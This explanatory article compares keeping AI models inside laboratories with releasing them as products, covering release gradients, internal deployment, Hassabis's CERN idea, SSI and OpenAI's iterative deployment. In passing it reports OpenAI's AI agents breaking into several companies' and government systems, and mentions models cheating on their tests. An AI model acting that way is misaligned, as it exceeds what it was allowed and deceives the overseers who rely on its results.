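# Keeping AI research in the laboratory or releasing products: effects on science and safety

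## What can be kept closed, and how AI laboratories came to sell products

Artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories build AI systems and study how those systems behave. The best known, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also sell what they build. For every new system, they must decide what outsiders may learn about it, who may use it, and how soon.

A company can keep a system closed and still deploy it, though people often describe the two as alternatives. People who pay for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, use a system whose inner workings OpenAI keeps private. A company can also publish results from a system it hasn't released, as OpenAI did in October 2026 with hundreds of mathematical results from a model that none of its customers could use. What a developer shares and who can use the system are therefore better treated as separate questions.

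### What a developer can share or withhold

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program that has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, even without the developer's consent.

In closed research, the developer withholds findings, methods, weights or the working system from outsiders. It can withhold any one of the four and release the rest. Findings are what the research turned up, such as the shape of a protein, a proof, or the discovery that a model cheats on its tests. Methods are the training data, the code, the settings and the written account of how they fit together. A developer can keep the weights and still offer access to the working system by running the model on its own computers and returning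 answers to users' requests.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides the components a little differently, into the model itself, the parts that help outsiders analyse its risks (documentation, test results, details of the training data) and the parts that help them rebuild it (a technical paper, the training code, the configuration). These groups overlap. Nobody can reproduce the same model without all of its original training data, even with every other part, so a release can seem extensive and still leave other scientists unable to repeat the work. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, similarly distinguishes access to the data from access to the source code.

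### Who gets to use it

Deployment means putting a model to real use, whether by the developer's own staff, selected outsiders or the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, in which a tool exists but is not yet in operation. Under this distinction, a model that writes a laboratory's code is already deployed, even if customers don't know it exists.

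In a limited release, the developer gives chosen outside users access before, or instead of, the general public. In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. Either kind of release can run through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer keeps the weights, so it can watch for misuse, set limits and cut a user off. This arrangement is usually called *structured access*, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to the researcher Shevlane.

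Publishing a model's weights is the most open form of release, and the developer cannot undo it. To illustrate the loss of control, OpenAI (2024) described in a comment to a United States government agency how it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. Users who hold the weights can also often remove a model's safeguards. In the same comment, OpenAI credits open weights with letting academics study a model's internals and letting users run the model on their own devices and adapt it to their needs.

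Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and all other components come with the weights. A leak can make a model more open than its developer chose. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the launch.

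The gradient is still in use, but it mostly ranks models from closed to open by access to the model, which is a weakness for this subject. Solaiman put Gopher, a DeepMind language model, at the fully closed end, although DeepMind had described it at length in a paper. Two laboratories can rank the same even if one publishes everything it discovers with its model and the other publishes nothing.

The stages also matter because legal duties depend on them. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and bills, and judged that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper examined four frameworks as they stood in January 2026 and were less confident that internal use was covered. A proposed US federal law would have been enforceable only against systems released externally. California's and New York's laws address internal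 use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined.

### Four cases

AlphaFold is a specialised system, an AI built for the single task of predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins. DeepMind used it to predict about 200 million structures and put them in a free database hosted by the European Bioinformatics Institute. Biologists can look up a protein and see confidence scores for each part of its structure without running the model. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said the structures would have been hugely valuable as private property, but that one organisation could have explored only a small fraction of their uses. DeepMind also released the method, code and weights for that version of AlphaFold, though biologists could search the database just as easily if the company had kept all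 three private.

A chatbot sold by subscription is close to the opposite, because the customer gets a working system and little else. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models that customers can reach through ChatGPT, the company's coding tool Codex and its API. Solaiman observed that this kind of hosted access covers only the model and limits what outside researchers can study, since they can mostly just enter inputs and see the outputs.

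Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, is an example of a model with downloadable weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and OpenAI cannot control what they do with it. The model is not fully open, because OpenAI did not release the recordings it trained Whisper on. Ordinary consumer machines cannot run the largest models, so even when their weights are published, fewer people can use them than the word "open" implies.

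The newest case dates from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a large set of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), there were 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, and nearly every one came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The same model had produced the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which showed that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Many of the October proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, so readers could test the findings thoroughly without access to the model.

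OpenAI also disclosed a little about its method. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and said that it had tried about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. Reporting the number of problems tried was an improvement on its practice two months earlier. When OpenAI released ten proofs on 1 August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company gave its cost per solved problem, under $2,000, but not the number of problems it had failed to solve. OpenAI did not disclose how it built and trained the October model.

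| Case | Findings | Methods | Weights | Working system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold and its database | Free to all | Published | Downloadable | Anyone can run it; database users need not |
| Subscription chatbot | Some, at the developer's choice | Mostly withheld | Withheld | General release |
| Model with downloadable weights | Usually a paper | Partly published; training data often withheld | Public | Anyone with the hardware |
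| OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics model | Published, many in checkable form | A few details | Withheld | Staff only |

The mathematics model may count as internally deployed. OpenAI describes the work as evaluation, which sounds like development, but the model was doing work of great value to its owner, which fits Kwon and Casper's account of internal deployment. They warn about this blur between research and operational use because a company can use it to avoid regulation if a law exempts research but covers operational use.

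A model's place in the table can also change quickly. The ten August proofs came from an internal version of Astra, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September, so outsiders waited about five weeks. The October model has taken longer. OpenAI said then that it was working to release it responsibly, but *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) still described it as unreleased in late November. By then a mathematician at Anthropic had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using a research version of the company's model Claude that was also closed to the public.

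### From research to products

DeepMind began in 2010 with a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that "solve intelligence" meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. Stix and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and Google DeepMind's less demanding one, systems "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

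Neither step of the plan included a product. DeepMind's founders had a couple of million dollars and took no salary, and for months their program could not win a single point at the video game Pong. Google bought the company in 2014, but DeepMind continued to work much like a research laboratory. Its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the AlphaFold project started right afterwards.

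OpenAI's founders deliberately started it in December 2015 as a non-profit with nothing to sell. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "free from financial obligations", said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

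Less than five years later, in June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API. By then it had both a non-profit and a for-profit arm, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. GPT-3 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at its time. OpenAI had published the weights of its predecessor, GPT-2, in stages the year before, but it did not publish GPT-3's. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for an API: sales would help pay for research, smaller firms could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by narrowing access, which it cannot do once the weights are public.

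At first this was a limited release. Customers applied to a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live. Tens of thousands of people applied to a separate programme for academics, which initially admitted very few. In September OpenAI (2020) announced a licence for Microsoft to use GPT-3 in its own products. By March 2022 the API no longer had a waiting list.

OpenAI was only partly prepared to turn GPT-3 from a research project into a product. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledges that the company first saw GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system", and filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have.

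ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and let anyone with a web browser use a language model. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. He said at Stanford that chatbots had turned AI into a commercial technology that companies could scale up with engineering and money.

Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows that language models tended towards openness until GPT-2, after which closed or restricted access became more common, especially for powerful models from large companies. Over the same period, the public gained the use of systems it could once only have read about, but outside researchers got less access to the weights and methods.

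### Where the positions part

Hassabis says that ideally he would have built AGI more slowly, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and released specialised tools such as AlphaFold along the way. OpenAI holds that there is a limit to what anyone can learn in a laboratory, and that releasing models step by step, which it calls iterative deployment, makes later ones safer. Anthropic competes at the frontier, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

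Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether more years in the laboratory would have produced more science or only delayed it. Another is how much of the money from products reaches research that would otherwise have gone unfunded. OpenAI's argument depends on public use exposing faults that testing misses, and on the developer finding them early enough to matter. Publishing methods and results helps other scientists but may also help people who want to do harm. Withholding them has drawbacks too, and the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on its releases fear a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". People also disagree about whether any single company can wait when its competitors do not.

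The last question has become pressing only recently. Mills reports that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. The companies' own staff disagree about whether keeping a model internal makes it any safer.

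## The case for keeping AI in the laboratory longer

Some people who build frontier models would have preferred to keep them in the laboratory for years longer. Hassabis wanted the whole field to build general AI slowly and together, while giving the world specialised tools in the meantime. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, has tried a version that one company can carry out alone. In June 2024 he and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, without selling weaker products along the way. People in the field call this plan a *straight shot*.

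### Hassabis's slower path

In November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Hassabis was already urging developers not to move fast and break things, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. ChatGPT caught Google off guard, so his wish for slower releases would be somewhat easier to discount if he had first voiced it afterwards.

In 2025 he told the Guardian that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". Cleo Abram, who makes explanatory videos about technology, read him this quote in an April 2026 interview and asked about the gains and losses from the turn to commercial AI. His answer, transcribed on the site Versolexis, is the fullest account he has given of what he would have done instead.

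In Hassabis's ideal world, the best scientists would have worked together in "a kind of CERN-like effort" and made sure they understood each step towards AGI. He thought this might take a decade longer, or even two. Meanwhile, developers would have built many narrow systems, giving humanity early benefits such as cures for cancer, new energy sources or new materials. In the Stanford talk that McDowell published in June, Hassabis said he would have followed the same plan if he had had a magic wand, and put the delay at "maybe 10 years". He didn't explain how he arrived at either figure.

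The argument rests on four premises, which Hassabis does not set out separately:

1. Understanding a new kind of AI takes time, and companies now build it faster than anyone can understand it.
2. Specialised systems can bring large benefits early.
3. Developers can build those systems without first building AGI.
4. A shared facility could keep the whole field to a pace that scientists choose.

If all of these claims are true, waiting longer for AGI does fairly little harm, since the cures arrive anyway, and the extra years make the most dangerous part of the work safer.

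Hassabis has good grounds for saying that understanding lags behind. He told his Stanford audience that leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of the checks AI needs, because the science isn't settled. Extra years would help only if researchers spent them settling it, so he wants a shared institution as well as a delay. Its members would criticise one another's ideas and test each system rigorously, with no rival about to launch a product.

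Hassabis's main evidence for early benefits is AlphaFold. He says that three million researchers in 190 countries use it, including people who study crops and neglected tropical diseases and could never have paid for the laboratory work. Within about a year of its release, other teams had combined its predictions with experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, the very large gateway through which material enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. New medicines take longer. He told Abram that the field was still mostly working to understand diseases, though some drugs that AlphaFold had helped develop were in clinical trials. He also said at Stanford that there "should be 20 AlphaFolds" and that developers should stop talking about curing cancer and do it. The premise is therefore supported by one outstanding success and a lot of hope that others like it were within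 reach.

It is hard to judge whether developers can build such tools without AGI. AlphaFold shows that they sometimes can, and Sutskever, who is no ally of Google's, also thinks that an AI could be superintelligent and still narrow. But Hassabis told Abram that the narrow systems might use general algorithms that researchers were developing for AGI, and at Stanford he talked of breaking off bits of the general work. If the tools depend on general research, slowing that research would slow some of them. Protein folding was also an unusually good problem for a specialised system. It had a clear goal, and biologists had spent 50 years collecting about 150,000 structures that a program could learn from. Few diseases offer a comparable goal and body of data. And the ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026 came from an internal version of Astra, a general model, so the choice between general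 AI and scientific results is less clear-cut than it was when Hassabis formed his plan.

The plan also assumed that language would be difficult. Hassabis said that he and others had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before a machine could handle language, concepts and abstractions. If they had been right, general AI would have stayed a research problem for years, and a research institution would have been the natural place to work on it. But transformers, the design behind today's language models, turned out to be enough when combined with some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. To his surprise, a model could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. Any company with enough engineers and money could then join in, and many did.

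### What Hassabis concedes to release

Hassabis sees benefits in the race as well as harms. He told Abram that commercial pressure has made progress much faster, which helps all the good uses of AI. It has also given ordinary people technology that is perhaps three to six months behind what the laboratories have. This lets society adjust in small steps, which he thinks is probably better than having no AGI one day and AGI the next. He also said that developers can't fully understand their systems until millions of people have stress-tested them, however good the in-house testing is.

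His last two points create a problem for his own plan. Under it, the public would have spent ten or twenty years with protein databases and better medicines, then met AGI more or less at once, which is the shock he is glad to avoid. The plan also includes nothing to replace the millions of testers. Many biologists would have used the specialised tools, but looking up a protein doesn't show how a general system behaves when somebody tries to trick it. The shared institution would have had more time to understand its systems, but by his own account it would have lacked one of the main ways to do that.

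A defender of the plan could add a limited release, in which the institution lets thousands of outside scientists and testers use each general system before anyone starts on the next. This would allow some of the testing and gradual adjustment that a public release allows, without the pressure of sales targets. It would also show outsiders what had become possible, which would give them a reason to build their own systems. Hassabis doesn't mention such a step when he describes the plan, but the case is weaker without one.

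### Who would join, govern and enforce a CERN for AI

CERN's members share machines that most of them could not afford to build alone. The laboratory's founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN also never has to stop anyone else from doing physics, because nobody makes money from a rival collider.

An AI facility meant to control the pace of development would differ on each of these points. Hassabis calls AI a dual-purpose technology, so the member states' armies would take an interest from the start. If the facility published its methods, as CERN does, outside companies could use them to go faster. If it kept them secret, it would look less like CERN and more like a secret weapons laboratory run by many governments. It could control the pace of the field only if everyone capable of building frontier models either joined or stopped. Hassabis describes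 a double race, between companies and between the United States and China, in which anyone who holds back gives an advantage to those who don't, and both races would continue if the facility included only those willing to join.

Even those willing to keep AI in the laboratory might struggle to fund it. Feresin (2026) reported in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* that the scientific case for CERN's next collider is settled but its funding is not. Public estimates in 2025 put OpenAI's spending on research experiments at $5–6 billion a year. At that rate, the collider's $19 billion cost, which governments are hesitating to fund, would cover between three and four years of one company's experiments.

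Not everyone who calls for a CERN for AI wants to slow AI development. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, argues for a European one and treats it as a founding political act, almost a constitution in the form of infrastructure. Kettmaier wants it to establish who owns what, who governs what, at what scale, and which communities get the return. These questions also apply to Hassabis's version, and he has left them mostly open. But a European facility whose purpose is public ownership would add another competing developer. Even if it did excellent work, it might have no effect on when American or Chinese companies release their models.

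Enforcement is more plausible than it used to be. In June 2026 the United States government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). So at least one government can hold back a frontier model. But the freeze lasted only weeks, and it stopped a release, which is much easier to detect than research inside a company. Hassabis also told Axios that dangerous capabilities could be in open models, beyond any government's control, within 18 months. A facility that took several years to set up would not be ready by then.

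Hassabis no longer asks for one. "We have to deal with the world as we find it," he told Abram. His July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, makes the much smaller request of an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money, and independent experts would hold most of the board seats.

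This proposal keeps some of the CERN idea. Outside scientists would examine each model, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough. But the companies would still build separately, and the usual delay would be at most a month, whereas Hassabis once wanted ten or twenty years.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the smaller request, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful (Fortune, 2026). In September OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026). Two weeks later Stan (2026) described the body as the laboratories' own plan, although they had first wanted federal oversight. A company gives up far less by accepting a test before release than by handing its research to a shared institution, so this support is little evidence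 that anyone would have joined a CERN for AI. If the companies run the standards body themselves, the people who decide on a slowdown will also be the ones with the most to lose from it.

### SSI's private version

SSI can keep its AI in the laboratory without anyone else's agreement. Sutskever explained the reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that a company with products has to take part in the "rat race", which forces it to make difficult trade-offs. He thought it would be nice to stay out of the market, concentrate on research and "come out only when we are ready, and not before". He also said that a company without customers can put more of its money and computing power into research.

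This argument is more modest than Hassabis's. SSI's silence doesn't slow its competitors, and the company doesn't offer a stream of cures in the meantime. Its researchers do gain freedom from deadlines that other people set, which may well lead to more careful work. But a laboratory without customers can also be careless, so the result depends on the people.

Staying closed also avoids alerting rivals to what is possible, an advantage that Sutskever touched on without presenting it as one. Patel suggested that the first company to release a system that learns as well as a person would show everyone else how to build one. Sutskever thought that rivals would learn only that such a system was possible, but that this would be enough to set them all trying to work out how. ChatGPT had roughly that effect. According to Hassabis, the leading laboratories already had similar language models, and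 ChatGPT showed them how many people wanted to use one.

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, however, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He gave two reasons the plan might change. First, superintelligence might take a long time. He forecast five to twenty years for a system that could learn as well as people do and then surpass them. Second, he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where it can affect people's lives. He thought people would learn incomparably more from watching an AI do something than from reading an essay about what AI will do.

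Patel also objected that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He couldn't think of a field of engineering that had made its products safe mainly by thinking. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. In his view, every sensible plan is gradual, and developers differ only over what they release first.

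His picture of superintelligence makes that reply more persuasive, but it also weakens the plan. He imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little, is eager to learn, and then goes out to become a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. Such a system would do much of its learning after deployment, by trial and error. SSI could perfect the learning method in the laboratory, but it could not complete the system's learning there or test in advance everything the system would become.

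Sutskever said that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He reasoned that almost nobody can imagine very powerful AI, including most of the people who work on it, so "you've got to be showing the thing." He predicted that as people saw stronger systems, governments and the public would want to act, fierce competitors would start to cooperate on safety, and AI companies would become much more paranoid. He hedged about whether this would change SSI's plans.

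Sutskever and Hassabis value public exposure for partly different reasons, and the difference affects how much a laboratory has to release. Hassabis wants millions of people to find a system's faults, which they can do only by using it. Sutskever mostly wants people to believe in what is coming. A developer could go some way towards that without selling anything, by giving public demonstrations or by publishing results from a closed model, as OpenAI did in October 2026. A private laboratory could therefore address most of Sutskever's worry without competing commercially, but it would still need another way to find its systems' faults.

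### What checks a laboratory that publishes nothing

SSI has kept its work so private that outsiders can only guess whether its plan has changed. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake in the company, which then had no product, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a product might be close. This was speculation, which SSI could have reduced by publishing even a little of its work.

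Among outsiders, investors have the best view of SSI's research. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's deal with SSI, Nvidia settled on the deal after close contact with the company's highly secret research. That contact is a real check on the quality of the research but a poor one on its safety, because Nvidia wants SSI to succeed on Nvidia's chips and doesn't owe the public a report on what it saw. Sutskever told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself "and anyone else" that its approach was correct, but SSI will have to show other people some evidence to convince them.

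Whether the plan survives then depends largely on the founders. Sutskever told Patel that Meta had offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion, and that he refused. His co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. Accepting the offer could have ended the plan, and the public had no say in the decision.

DeepMind's history is a reason to doubt that such arrangements last. Abram recounted that Hassabis sold the company to Google because Google promised to let it concentrate on science. He had also obtained a pledge that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. The sale did give DeepMind years of research, including its work on AlphaFold. Then ChatGPT appeared, and Hassabis also became responsible for Google's AI products. The military pledge no longer holds either. TIME reported that Google now sells AI services to armed forces, including those of the United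 States and Israel. Hassabis had wanted to keep AI in the laboratory, and his was one of the best protected in the industry, but it stayed apart from the market for only about nine years.

Outside regulation might not fill the gap. Hassabis proposes testing models when developers are preparing to release them, so a straight-shot laboratory could work for years without submitting anything. His framework would also encourage leading laboratories to publish technical details, protect their systems, vet key staff and fund safety research. But it would identify those laboratories by their models' benchmark scores, which a company that shows its models to nobody need not report. The state laws that do cover internal use leave important terms undefined. To reach a laboratory like SSI, a regulator would have to start its review when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, whether or not the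 developer plans to release it, and would need a way to find out when a model has reached that point.

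## The case for releasing products step by step

OpenAI releases each model to a gradually widening group, watches what happens, and applies the lessons to the next one, a practice called iterative deployment. It doesn't think a developer can make AI safe by doing most of its work before it has a customer, as SSI hopes to do. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

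Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still defended the policy in November 2026, after the company's AI agents had broken into several companies' systems and some government systems. According to 凤凰网科技's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he told the DealBook conference that these incidents were part of learning, and that facing reality is the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe.

### Continuous progress and sudden jumps

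How much developers can learn from releasing products step by step depends on whether AI improves suddenly or gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If it does, developers can learn little about AGI from today's models, and the most they can do is rehearse by treating a weak model as if it were dangerous. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, each model gives developers practice for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

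Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could wipe out humanity, expects a sudden jump in AI capability. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki reports that he compares it to the nuclear bomb, which a country either has or doesn't, and no slightly weaker bomb comes first as a warning. He also points to the jump from chimpanzees to humans, which came after animals had gradually become more intelligent over hundreds of millions of years.

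Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that he doesn't expect AI to go instantly from useless to improving itself. But he does expect phase changes, points at which precautions that worked for one model stop working for the next. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, may have been examples. He worries most that a gain in capability could break a safety method and make the failure more dangerous at the same time.

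This argument is harder for OpenAI to answer than Yudkowsky's, because models' safeguards could fail suddenly even if the models become more useful at a steady rate. OpenAI partly agrees, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If progress is uneven, practising on present models still has some value, but less than it would if progress were continuous.

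### Learning, adaptation and earlier benefits

OpenAI claims that iterative deployment helps developers learn about faults and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and gets useful tools to people sooner. A release can achieve one of these without the others.

Developers learn most when they run the model on their own computers, where they can see misuse and respond to it. OpenAI says it couldn't have gained its early insights into misuse without real-world use, and even Hassabis accepts that in-house testing isn't enough. This may not require a general release, though, since several thousand chosen outsiders might find many of the same faults.

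Adaptation does require the public, or at least its institutions, to take part. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes a gradual transition in which people experience AI for themselves, the economy adjusts and governments put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". By April 2026, in *Our principles*, OpenAI had extended the idea of adaptation to include building defences against AI as well as getting used to it. If models make it easier to create a new pathogen, society will need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. If models get better at hacking, defenders should quickly use them to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. But these examples support a limited release, in which defenders get access before everyone else.

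Getting the benefits sooner is a reason to release a model, but it doesn't make the release safer. OpenAI's users say ChatGPT helps them work, create and learn, and they would have gone without that help during a ten-year delay. Earlier release also earns OpenAI money. Mowshowitz thinks the case for iterative deployment is primarily a business one, and that the safety case supports it for now more or less by coincidence. If he is right, the safety case could later stop supporting it, and OpenAI would have a financial reason to be slow to notice.

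### Aircraft, Linux and learning from failure

Patel told Sutskever that aircraft and Linux had become safer as people used them and corrected their faults, and that he saw no reason why AGI should be different. He added that a malevolent machine isn't the only danger, because nobody knows what people will do with something so powerful. He argued that gradual access would spread out the impact and help people prepare.

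The comparison works only if people can see the failures, survive them and correct them. When an aircraft crashes, investigators examine the wreckage to find the cause. But someone who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails doesn't report it, and a user misled by a model may be satisfied with its answer.

After each plane crash, other aircraft kept flying and their makers learned from the wreckage. But people who fear superintelligence worry about a failure after which nobody can correct anything. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about deployments that a developer cannot undo, or that are powerful enough to stop people from undoing them.

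A developer that keeps the weights can restrict a faulty model within hours, which is faster than most repairs to aircraft. Mowshowitz accepts more aggressive releases of hosted models for that reason. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict the model. Even with a hosted model, a correction may not last, because a new model may have learned different faults, whereas programmers can keep a repair to Linux in later versions.

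Besides learning from use, aviation relies on manufacturers to test a new airliner and regulators to certify it before it carries passengers. Patel's examples are good support for learning from the everyday faults of hosted chatbots, but they are much less reassuring about a rare, catastrophic failure.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried a gradual release in 2019, before it had anything to sell. In February it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers) and had learned to predict the next word from eight million web pages. It could continue a text for a page or more, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. On topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable.

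OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code, and published a paper and a model less than a tenth of the size. It feared that people would use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

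MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought withholding GPT-2 was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. An open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as deepfakes. It argued that access should be suppressed for only certain dangerous technologies, and that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, challenged the widespread belief that access to AI is good in itself.

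In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside partners.

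Much of what OpenAI learned came from these partners. In August it reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the best GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In November OpenAI reported that the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, well short of the 99.9% or more that OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need.

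OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, though it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still completed the staged release to give the field a full test case.

Public use contributed little to these findings beyond showing that nobody had noticed serious misuse of the smaller versions. The research on persuasion, propaganda and detection could have gone ahead with selected partners alone. The GPT-2 case is therefore better evidence for limited release, with time for research between stages, than for putting each new model into a mass-market product.

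### The dispute over GPT-2

In its March 2025 account, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking. In the current text, OpenAI says it treated its systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" and "initially" didn't release the model. Mowshowitz quoted an earlier version that called the caution "disproportionate" and omitted "initially", which made it seem that OpenAI had never released GPT-2.

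Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025) also reports his concession that an immediate full release would probably have been fine, though he said this didn't make it a responsible choice given the information available in 2019.

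The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In its announcement, OpenAI gave spam, abuse and fake news as its reasons and didn't mention a jump to AGI. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, later described the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, which is close to what OpenAI now claims for iterative deployment. But the plan was less settled at the start than Brundage suggests. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it didn't announce the staged release until May.

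OpenAI's former policy lead was more concerned about future decisions. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that he feared a burden of proof under which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Mowshowitz also defends the caution over GPT-2. He says the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of releasing gradually is to test whether a model is harmless while its developer can still turn it off. GPT-2 doesn't quite fit that description, because OpenAI published the weights at every stage and so could hold back later versions but not withdraw those it had already released.

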